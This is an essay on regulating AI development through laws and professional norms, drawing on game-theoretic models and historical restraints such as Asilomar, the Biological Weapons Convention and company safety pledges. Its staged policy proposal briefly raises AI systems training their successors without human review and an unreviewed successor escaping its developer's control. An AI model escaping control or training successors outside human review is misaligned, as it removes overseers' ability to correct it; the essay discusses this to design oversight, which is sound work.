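Colleagues are often best placed to notice a crime. According to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' figures for 2014, tips first exposed 42.2% of frauds, while law enforcement agencies detected 2.2% on their own. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) models what happens when a law depends on such tips but conflicts with a norm.

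Each person in the model has a preferred level of some risky behaviour, *θ*, between 0 and 1, and chooses an actual level, *B*. She then has to work with a colleague whom the model picks at random. She loses out if her behaviour differs from her own preference, and also if it differs from her colleague's, because mismatched people work badly together:

Loss = *a*(*B* − *θ*)² + (1 − *a*)(*B* − *B*<sub>colleague</sub>)²

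The smaller *a* is, the more she cares about fitting in. Without a law, she chooses *aθ* + (1 − *a*)*m*, where *m* is the average preference. People therefore cluster around the average, and this cluster is the norm. The full model also counts the harm other people's behaviour does to her.

Now the government caps the behaviour at *L*. Inspectors catch a law-breaker with probability *η*. If they don't, her colleague can still report her, but only if the colleague obeys the law. A law-breaker who is caught pays a fine *φ* and must reduce her behaviour to *L*.

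Reporting has a cost too. It forces the law-breaker down to *L*, and if *L* is far below the norm, the two colleagues will then match even less well than before. Newcomers in the model work with older people who formed their habits under the old law and may keep them. None of these older people will report a newcomer for carrying on as before if:

*L* < (1 − *a*)*m* − *a*

If *a* is 0.05 and *m* is 0.5, behaviour ranges from 0.475 to 0.525, and nobody reports if the new cap is below 0.425. With a cap of 0.10, for example, the most cautious older person, at 0.475, differs from the riskiest newcomer, at 0.525, by only 0.05. If she reported him, they would differ by 0.375.

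Newcomers then have only the inspectors to fear. Suppose they catch one law-breaker in ten and the fine is 1. The table shows the costs for an average newcomer working with an average older colleague.

| Change in the law | Cost of obeying | Expected cost of breaking the law |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.10 at once | 0.160 | 0.116 |
| First step: cap of 0.31 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| Second step, a generation later: cap of 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.107 |

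If he obeys the sudden cap, he moves 0.4 away from both his own preference and his colleague's behaviour, a loss of 0.4², or 0.16. If he breaks the law, he has a one-in-ten chance of paying the fine and taking that loss anyway, so his expected loss is 0.1 × 1.16, or 0.116. Because this is smaller, he breaks the law, as do all the other newcomers. If the cap is introduced in two steps, nobody breaks it, because everyone has already come down to 0.31 when the second step begins and the remaining change is smaller. Once everyone is at 0.10, a person who goes above it stands out, and colleagues benefit from reporting him.

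In this example, the defiance lasts only one generation, because later newcomers who obey can report their law-breaking elders. Acemoglu and Jackson show that some law-breaking can continue indefinitely if the fine is too low.

Their proof that gradual tightening works requires each step, *ε*, to be small enough that:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*ε*² < *ηφ*

With these numbers, *ε* must be below about 0.23. The condition can't hold if the expected fine, *ηφ*, is below *a*. So in this proof, gradual tightening reduces the need for inspection but does not eliminate it.

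Smoking bans fit the model. Acemoglu and Jackson note elsewhere that governments banned smoking first in places such as restaurants and cinemas and later in offices, and that norms changed along the way. But people may widely ignore a ban that conflicts with a norm, as happened with duelling. In their 2014 working paper, they recount that Louis XIII of France outlawed duelling in 1626, yet French officers reportedly fought 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. The authorities seldom saw a duel, and most witnesses approved of the practice.

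American civil rights laws are harder to reconcile with gradualism. They conflicted sharply with norms in the South, but Acemoglu and Jackson credit their enforcement with fundamentally changing those norms. A government willing to pay for enforcement can sometimes succeed with laws that go well beyond what the public supports.

If the model holds for AI, legislators should avoid petty rules that nearly everyone breaks, because an engineer who has broken one may be afraid to report something serious. They can also offer rewards or an amnesty to people who come forward. They should expect fewer reports from a laboratory that hires only people who share its attitude to risk, since law-breakers in the model are safer when they work with other law-breakers. Stanford News (2014) quotes the view that it is "very hard to de-stigmatize whistleblowing", because whistleblowing often means reporting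 on one's own community.

The biggest problem with applying the model to AI is that its norms change from one generation of people to the next, while an AI company may train several systems a year. Introducing rules gradually also gives researchers several rules to dread instead of one, and resentment tends to be strongest before a rule takes effect. A government can limit this resentment by announcing the whole timetable at the start.

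### When sanctions help in a race

Acemoglu and Jackson's model leaves out competition to finish first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at a faster speed, *s*, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

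If the prize is large and the race is short, the smaller costs and profits along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers share the prize equally. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they reach it *s* times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both do better by being safe if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

That doesn't mean they will be safe. An unsafe developer who races a safe one wins the whole prize, and the safe one gets nothing. Developers in the model copy whoever is doing well. Safety spreads only if it pays better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires:

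*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries fall at risks of about 33% and 78%. The table gives each developer's average gain per round when the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe winner.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe, against an even mix | Unsafe, against an even mix | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 25 | 90 | Developers take risks and do better that way |
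| 60% | 50 | 30 | 25 | 45 | Developers take risks but would do better if all were safe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 25 | 11.25 | Developers choose safety without being forced |

Only the middle case needs a sanction. If a regulator punishes every unsafe developer when the risk is 20%, it may stop risk-taking that benefits the developers. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. But the risk may be unknown until people are already using the technology.

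Han and colleagues propose punishing only broken promises. Before each race, developers can promise to take safety precautions. If one of them cheats, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. A developer who makes no promise faces no penalty, but the most successful promise-keepers also skip precautions when racing such a rival, so it can't exploit them. When Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread, developers who openly took risks prevailed when the risk was low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers who kept their promises and punished cheats prevailed. Weak punishments let some cheats survive.

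Rewards could also help. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that rewarding safe behaviour avoids over-regulation in conditions where punishment causes it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reviews the research and concludes that penalties tied to voluntary commitments can greatly reduce unsafe behaviour in the middle range without suppressing useful risk-taking elsewhere.

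This is a reasonable way to regulate a risky product whose failure ruins only its maker. It is much less suitable for AI that could cause a catastrophe, because in the model a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings but harms no one else. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers gain 60 each instead of 50. That advantage would disappear if a disaster also harmed the public by more than the value of the prize. A regulator who used the first boundary without counting harm to the public would permit far too much unsafe development.

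Another question is who would punish those who break the rules. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with other problems in which everyone would gain from restraint but each has reason to defect. On an index that Dasdan describes as heuristic, transformative AI ranks as harder to govern than climate change or nuclear weapons. The ranking depends on Dasdan's own ratings, but it is a fair reason not to rely on promises that nobody can enforce.

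### Biologists paused first and wrote rules later

Biologists have tried putting norms before rules. In 1974, several leading American researchers published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They wanted time to work out how dangerous the experiments were. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that might be more dangerous. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding.

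The sequence helped because researchers had proposed the restraint themselves before the NIH required it, and many had already accepted something stricter. Asilomar is therefore poor evidence for gradual tightening, since the rules loosened from a pause to permission with precautions. It is better evidence that a funder can turn an existing practice into a requirement without much resistance.

The scientists also had advantages that AI researchers lack. They were a fairly small community, and many depended on the same funder. Even so, the pause did not bind Soviet scientists, who continued recombinant-DNA experiments. The Soviet Union had recently started a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat. Its scientists had not promised to pause, so no sanction for breaking a promise could have applied to them.

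The influenza researchers acted later in the process. In January 2012, after the outcry over the bird flu experiments on ferrets had begun, they announced a 60-day pause on such work. They extended it to about a year while governments and funders reviewed the precautions. The experiments that caused the outcry had already been done, so the pause could only delay further ones.

In October 2014, the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments that could make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to catch. It asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government began requiring a special review of the riskiest proposals before funding them. The voluntary pause had not settled which experiments were acceptable, so officials had to decide this later without a clear norm to follow.

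An executive order in May 2025 was more abrupt. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or contagious in certain ways. The suspension was to last until officials replaced a policy published only the year before, which they were given 120 days to do. Institutions that broke the new rules could lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. Researchers therefore faced a possible heavy penalty while many of the details were still unwritten. Based on Acemoglu and Jackson's model, we would expect few reports from colleagues in that situation, although the threat of losing that funding may make universities police themselves.

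The order also called for a plan to cover research that funding conditions can't reach because it receives no federal money. That gap would be much larger in privately funded AI.

### AI companies' promises become legal duties

AI companies made safety promises before most governments made rules. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that named dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards it would need before going further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and in May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one. California and the EU then turned parts of this practice into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026.

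| | California's act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those that train with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Those that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | The company must publish one and follow it | The law requires companies to assess and reduce risks; the voluntary code asks signatories to write a framework |
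| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's approach resembles Han and colleagues' solution, because the state can punish a company for breaking its own promises. The important difference is that a large developer must make some. It can still choose how much to promise, and if it expects penalties for missing an ambitious target, it has a reason to set a modest one. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes and explains the change. Even Anthropic, which is known for its safety promises, abandoned its commitments to pause.

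The EU gives companies less freedom than California does to set their own standard, since they must reduce serious risks whatever their frameworks promise. But EU officials have to judge whether the reduction is good enough, which is harder than checking whether a company did what it said. The EU's penalties are also much larger. For a company with €10 billion in annual sales, California's maximum fine for a single violation is about 0.01% of revenue, so it works mainly by embarrassing the company.

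California's act protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and the EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections may matter more than the fines, because company frameworks had already taught many employees what good practice should look like. Those employees can recognise a breach and know where to report it.

The voluntary frameworks gave legislators a practice to copy and made it difficult for companies to claim that the duty was impossible to meet. Norms were not the only influence on the two laws. Politicians were also responding to public concern, and some companies lobbied against stricter rules.

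### A plan for AI that trains its successors

Suppose a government wants to stop AI systems from training their successors without human review. A training run would count as unreviewed if an AI system chose the data, the training program or the goals of a new model, and no named person examined those choices before the run began. Researchers could still use AI as an assistant. Because the rule restricts a way of working rather than a subject, it should threaten fewer careers than a ban on automated research.

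Promises alone would probably be too weak. In Han and colleagues' model, if skipping review doubled a laboratory's speed, developers would choose review voluntarily only when the risk of disaster exceeded 83%. But the government would have some support among researchers. Most of those Field and colleagues interviewed feared the automation of AI research, and they agreed far more about disclosure than about red lines. This suggests starting with disclosure and adding a prohibition later.

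The timings and percentages below are judgements that a government should revise as it learns more.

| Stage | Measure | When to move on | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Respected engineers from several laboratories define adequate review. Companies publish the share of large runs that meet the definition. The law protects anyone who reports a false figure. | After six months, or as soon as someone uncovers a hidden unreviewed run | Companies rename the work, or careful laboratories relax when they see the average |
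| 2 | The law makes disclosure compulsory and lets inspectors examine training records. | When inspectors confirm that laboratories review at least 80% of large runs, or after a year at the latest | Companies' figures don't match the records, or employees stop reporting after a colleague loses her job |
| 3 | No large run may start until a named reviewer approves it. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the breach, and the regulator can halt a run. | When reviewers have reliably caught deliberate test faults for a year | Reviewers miss the faults, or companies split runs to stay below the limit |
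| 4 | The rule extends to smaller runs, and governments negotiate matching rules abroad. | Regular reviews decide whether to tighten or relax it | Unreviewed work grows in countries without the rule |

The 80% condition reflects Acemoglu and Jackson's argument that colleagues help enforce a law when it is close to what they already do. But if laboratories were reviewing only 20% of large runs after a year, voluntary pressure would have failed, and the government would have to legislate against common practice. It would also have to pay for much more inspection, because it could expect few tips.

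The test faults in the third stage help show whether reviewers are catching problems or only signing off. Inspectors could secretly add 20 known problems to the training plans that reviewers see. If the reviewers caught only five, the company might have no effective human check, even with a signature for every run. More time, better tools or simpler training plans might help. If none of these worked, the government would have to consider whether people could review such systems at all.

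The government should override the timetable and impose an immediate moratorium on unreviewed runs if an unreviewed successor escapes its developer's control or a leading company refuses to let inspectors in. It should state in advance what would end the moratorium, such as inspectors finding the cause of the escape and confirming that the company has fixed it. The influenza pause came after the experiments that alarmed people, and a successor model might be much harder to contain than a laboratory virus.

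The fourth stage is the hardest because no single country can stop the work from moving abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several more ambitious proposals, including *AI 2040: Plan A* by Thomas Larsen and colleagues and William MacAskill's idea of a global convention to govern an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Such negotiations could take years, so diplomats should begin them during the first stage. Meanwhile, the government should record where laboratories train their models and where their researchers work, so that it doesn't mistake a move abroad for compliance.

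## Judging which measures lasted

A plan with several stages works only if the early measures are still in force when the later ones begin. Some limits on science have survived for decades, while two well-known promises by AI companies ended early, one after less than seven years and the other after less than three. But how long a restraint lasted is a poor guide to how strong it was.

### How to tell whether a restraint held

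The first step is to find when people accepted the restraint and when it stopped affecting what they did. These dates can differ from the official ones, because a law may stay on the books long after everyone has started ignoring it, as the French law on duelling did.

The next step is to find out who was tempted to defect. If nobody could do the forbidden thing, or nobody had much to gain from it, years of compliance show very little. The useful figure is the number of years in which someone had both the means and a strong motive.

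The value of a clean record also depends on whether anyone would have noticed a breach. It is good evidence that a measure held if breaches are conspicuous, as with an illegal nuclear reactor, but weak evidence if they could happen in an ordinary-looking laboratory.

The final consideration is how the restraint ended. Someone may have broken it, a government may have repealed it, or a participant may have given it up because competitors were not bound by it. It may also have lost its relevance, as American controls on cryptography largely did once the ideas had spread. Some restraints end as planned, which is not a failure. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research before Asilomar always meant to resume it once they had agreed on precautions.

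### Why success is hard to notice

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, argues that restraint looks rarer than it is because few people hear about the weapons that somebody decided not to build. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

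A list like this can also make restraint look more common than it is. Governments drop projects that cost too much or probably won't work, and this is easy to mistake for restraint. Maas accepts that the motives are hard to separate and that bureaucratic infighting ended some projects. But he thinks worries about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure made a real difference in a few cases.

His oddest example is of an expressive effect without a law. For centuries, people in England did not pursue mechanical sawmills because many of them wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

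Most of the restraints below combined law and norms, so comparing these restraints can suggest which combinations last but can't isolate the effect of either one.

| Restraint | Dates | Form | Was anyone strongly tempted? | Would others have seen a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force since 1975 | Law and norm | Yes, the Soviet Union | Often not | Secret breach lasting about two decades, but the treaty survives |
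| 14-day limit on embryo research | Proposed in 1979, British law from 1990 | Law and norm | Hardly anyone before 2016 | Probably, if the scientists published | Scientists loosened their guidelines in 2021 |
| Bans on heritable genome editing | Vary by country | Law and norm | A few scientists | Probably, but only after a birth | One known breach, then stricter law |
| Nuclear power rules | Much stricter in the US from about 1970 | Law and norm | Probably, but the gains were spread widely | Yes | Slowed or stopped construction in many countries |
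| Limits on human challenge trials | Several decades | Law and norm | Yes, during the COVID-19 pandemic | Yes | Held until after regulators had approved vaccines |
| Google's weapons pledge | June 2018 to February 2025 | Company promise | Yes | Only partly | Google withdrew it, citing global competition |
| Anthropic's pause commitments | September 2023 to February 2026 | Company promise | Increasingly | Only partly | Anthropic withdrew them, citing competition among other reasons |

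The answers about temptation and visibility are judgements, and a historian could dispute several of them.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, and 189 countries have joined. But it has no inspection system and leaves each country to police itself.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but kept developing biological weapons. Its secret programme, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted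 the programme only in 1992.

The treaty explains little of the United States' restraint, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. But the norm against them does seem to have survived the Soviet Union's breach. No government now admits to having biological weapons or wanting them, although Russia and North Korea are under suspicion. The Soviet Union lied to hide its programme, which suggests that it expected condemnation, though this did not make it end the programme.

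Chemical weapons are subject to a similar ban with inspectors. The ban and inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty in 2013, but international investigators could document the attacks and assign blame.

In AI research, as in biology, forbidden work can look like permitted work. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. A company could explain away a large electricity bill more easily than Soviet officials explained away an anthrax leak.

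### Fourteen days

In 1979, an American ethics board proposed that scientists not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Britain wrote the limit into law in 1990, and other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines. Around day 14, the embryo develops the first sign of a body plan, and after that it can no longer split into twins.

For decades, the 14-day limit hardly restricted scientists, because embryos in a dish did not survive much longer than a week. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States kept some alive for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments to stay within the limit. In May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many institutions follow, stopped forbidding longer experiments outright and suggested that committees could consider them case by case where the law and public opinion allowed.

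The limit had therefore existed for about 42 years when scientists loosened it, but it had restricted them for only the last five. They had a better reason for loosening it than the convenience a cynic would suspect, since experiments beyond day 14 might help to explain miscarriages and birth defects. They also changed the guidelines openly, and no one is known to have broken the limit before then.

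The new guidelines did not change British law. The legal limit outlasted the professional one because only Parliament can amend an act, while a scientific society can revise its guidelines by committee.

The 14-day limit was also unusually easy to apply, and clearer than most limits on AI. Anyone with the laboratory's records can check whether an experiment went past 14 days, and a scientist can't plausibly claim to have been unsure.

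### One scientist who went ahead

Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, because any children could pass the changes on to their descendants. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

Chinese guidelines already prohibited this but set no specific criminal penalty. A court later found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents. It convicted them of practising medicine illegally and sentenced He to three years in prison. Several scientists abroad had known something of his plans and were well placed to enforce the norm. Some had tried to talk him out of them, but none reported him or raised the alarm publicly.

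The breach seems to have strengthened the restraint. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and China amended its criminal law in 2021 to cover implanting edited embryos. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he also wanted to edit and implant embryos, Russia's health ministry called the plan premature.

A rule can survive being broken. When He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos, he harmed or endangered a few children, and other countries had time to respond before anyone repeated the experiment. A restraint on AI may not survive its first serious breach if that breach creates a system that nobody can control.

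### Reactors and volunteers

AI Impacts also studied nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Both had large potential benefits. A faster COVID-19 vaccine might have saved many thousands of lives, but the first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, but review boards permitted them sparingly.

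Italy banned nuclear power, while France kept building plants. In the United States, safety regulation raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold, according to AI Impacts. Where companies built fewer plants, they also learned less about building them cheaply and safely. This can make a restraint last longer, since people are less tempted by a technology that has stopped improving.

According to AI Impacts, regulators hold firm even with so much at stake because they take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and little blame for refusing something useful. Memorable disasters also help regulators hold firm. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated.

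A lasting restraint isn't necessarily a good one, because the same forces keep both wise and foolish rules in place. For example, an AI Impacts author thinks that public support for current nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken" and that the rules have led to deaths.

The author also doubts whether anyone was really tempted in either case. Society would have gained a great deal from earlier vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by being two months faster. Similarly, most of the public health benefits of replacing coal with nuclear power would have gone to people other than the plants' owners.

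### Google's weapons pledge

Google's pledge followed staff protests against Project Maven, a programme in which the company had been helping the US military analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it in April 2018, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

In its *AI Principles*, published in June 2018, Google said it would not design or deploy weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The list of exclusions ended with a warning that it "may evolve".

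Google gave up some business because of the pledge. It let the Maven contract expire, and in October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications. But Palantir and other contractors continued the work on Maven for the military.

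On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google had removed the whole section on work it would not do. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, never mentions weapons. Google gave as its reasons that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", and that democracies should lead it. It wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to develop AI that "supports national security". It also promised to follow international law and to weigh benefits against risks, but a company can reach almost any answer through such weighing.

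On 1 May 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried to stop the deal from inside the company and appealed to senior colleagues, and he left after Google signed. Turner recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that managers had insisted the company would not give in, and that nobody evaluated the framework he proposed.

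Employee pressure had led Google to make the pledge, but it did not stop Google from abandoning the pledge or making the later agreement. One possible reason is that Google had less to fear from resignations once its main rivals were doing military work too, since angry engineers could no longer easily move to a leading laboratory that refused such contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Biddle's employer, The Intercept, had to sue to get the records, which suggests that outsiders would have struggled to check whether Google was keeping its promise.

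### Anthropic's pause commitments

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous threshold before the required safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that commitment with modest promises, public goals and recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials ended after more powerful models had arrived. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. An executive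 told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The timing shows the temptation was growing. On 10 February, Anthropic said its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one in its new policy. It had by then published a report on the model's risks anyway, so it was not simply avoiding scrutiny.

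The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that it had an escape clause in a footnote. The original clause covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also note that a company that must pause once a model is dangerous has an incentive not to find the danger.

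On balance, they prefer an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. The drawback is that Anthropic can now publish a report concluding that a risk is unacceptably high and still release the model, with far less scandal than breaking a promise would have caused. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Some of the old policy worked. Anthropic credits it with forcing the company to build filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 and has kept. Other companies and lawmakers also copied parts of the policy. The parts that lasted were practical for one company to keep or had become law, but the commitment that would have meant stopping while others continued did not survive.

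Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, does contain promises to delay, but they depend on where competitors stand. The company will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it has a significant lead, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor has better safeguards than Anthropic does. This resembles the successful strategy in Han and colleagues' model, in which developers took precautions only with rivals who had promised to do the same. But real companies keep their progress secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

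On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). No rule clearly required the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The announcement came 12 days after the public statement calling Anthropic unsafe, but Amodei had been urging a slower pace since September, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the criticism influenced the decision.

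Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not treat a short delay as a disaster. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap may show roughly how much longer a company is willing to wait when its rivals have to wait too.

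Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI's development, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that even a slowdown across the United States would be too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement.

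### What remains after a repeal

A restraint can keep affecting people after it ends, and not always in the way its makers hoped. Between 2016 and 2020, American authorities repealed almost 100 environmental policies. Dinesh Puranam, Sungjin Kim, Jihoon Hong and Hai Che studied what happened after two Texas cities stopped restricting plastic shopping bags. Their results appear in the American Marketing Association's interview *Free Plastic Bags Are Back* (2026) and in Danelski's university report *After Repeals*.

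| | Austin | Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ban on single-use bags | Fee of 5 cents a bag |
| Time in force | Five years, 2013 to 2018 | Five months in 2015 |
| Rise in trash bag sales under the rule | 68% | 71% |
| Trash bag sales after the repeal | Still 38.6% above normal after 18 months | Back to normal after 13 months |
| Saving needed to cancel out the extra trash bags | One shopping bag every five trips | One shopping bag every seven trips |

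Shoppers had been using free bags to line their bins. When bans took those bags away, they bought trash bags, and many in Austin kept buying them after the ban was repealed and free bags returned. If the extra sales in Austin shrank by the same proportion each month after the repeal, they halved about every 22 months. They would then add up to about 32 months of extra sales at the rate seen during the ban, which lasted 60 months, so about a third of all the extra sales would have come after the repeal.

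The rules probably still reduced plastic use overall, because shoppers needed to save so few bags to make up for it. The researchers had no data on shopping bags, though, so they could not check this or whether people kept bringing their own. They suspect that habits lasted longer in Austin because the rule was in force longer there. That is plausible, but Austin had a ban and Dallas a fee, and two cities are too few to tell whether the length of the rule or its type made the difference.

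The result was different in Chicago, where the ban exempted paper bags and thicker plastic ones. A study published by the Cato Institute found that 82% of customers used those instead. Repealing the ban did not change bag use, because the ban had barely changed it. A later tax reduced the share of customers using disposable bags by 33 percentage points.

A regulator planning a temporary moratorium on some AI research should therefore ask which habits it will create. After it ended, laboratories might keep reviewing training runs, but they might also keep using the private servers and harmless-sounding project names they had adopted to avoid it. The plastic bag study shows that workarounds can last, but it measured only a workaround, so it can't show which kind of habit is more likely to last.

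### Law, norms and the two together

Laws did poorly when they had little support from the people they governed. Researchers and companies fought the American controls on cryptography, and the ideas spread despite them. The Soviet Union formally accepted a treaty, but its officials and scientists worked against it, and no inspector could stop them.

Norms without legal backing lasted while people had little to lose by following them. The disapproval that has kept geoengineering experiments out of the sky has lasted unusually long, but few people stood to make money from the experiments. Google and Anthropic abandoned their promises as they came to have more to lose by keeping them, and each company could do so by publishing a new document. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in less than three years, although most of the changes were small.

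Restraints that combined a law with a norm have the best record. Challenge trials stayed rare even in a pandemic, and the ban on heritable genome editing grew stricter after someone broke it. AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion and suggests this is because few people can judge whether a reactor design is safe, but anyone can condemn a company for building a reactor without permission. The law makes violations easy to recognize, and the norm brings condemnation that hurts violators far more than the fine does.

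A serious weakness of this comparison is that the mixed cases are also mostly the ones in which no single company could have made a fortune by defecting. Their success may therefore owe as much to weak temptation as to the combination of law and norms. American limits on stem cell funding, which scientists partly escaped with money from states and donors, suggest that even an official restriction weakens when someone else will pay. Nobody has yet tested a combination of law and norms against incentives to defect as strong as those in AI.

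### Why AI is a harder case

The money in AI goes to the companies that build it. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, far more than any hospital could have made from a challenge trial. Maas finds that countries and companies have more often held back from technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, or that belonged to a single institution. AI companies, by contrast, sell each version while they build the next, and several compete with one another.

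The number of competitors matters because one defection may be enough. Suppose that each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of abandoning a restraint in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep to it for *t* years is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>

If *p* is 2% a year, two developers have a 67% chance of both lasting ten years. For 12 developers, the number of companies that Williams and Freund count as having published safety policies, the chance is about 9%. The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes that developers act independently, although real companies watch one another. Inspections and penalties could make *p* much smaller, but it would have to fall to about 0.3% a year for 12 developers to have the same 67% chance.

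Only a few companies and two countries lead the field, which makes an agreement easier to reach than one might expect from these numbers. Barnett thinks the United States and China could make one and each bring in its allies. This would become harder if more countries developed advanced AI, if fewer of them sided with either power, or if the two went to war.

Barnett also explains why a lapse could do more lasting damage in AI than in most of the older cases. He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easy each would be to reverse.

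| Barnett's rating | Number of developments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies' political influence, countries refusing inspections |
| Difficult to reverse | 6 | Untracked chips, society's dependence on AI |
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | More efficient algorithms, the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |

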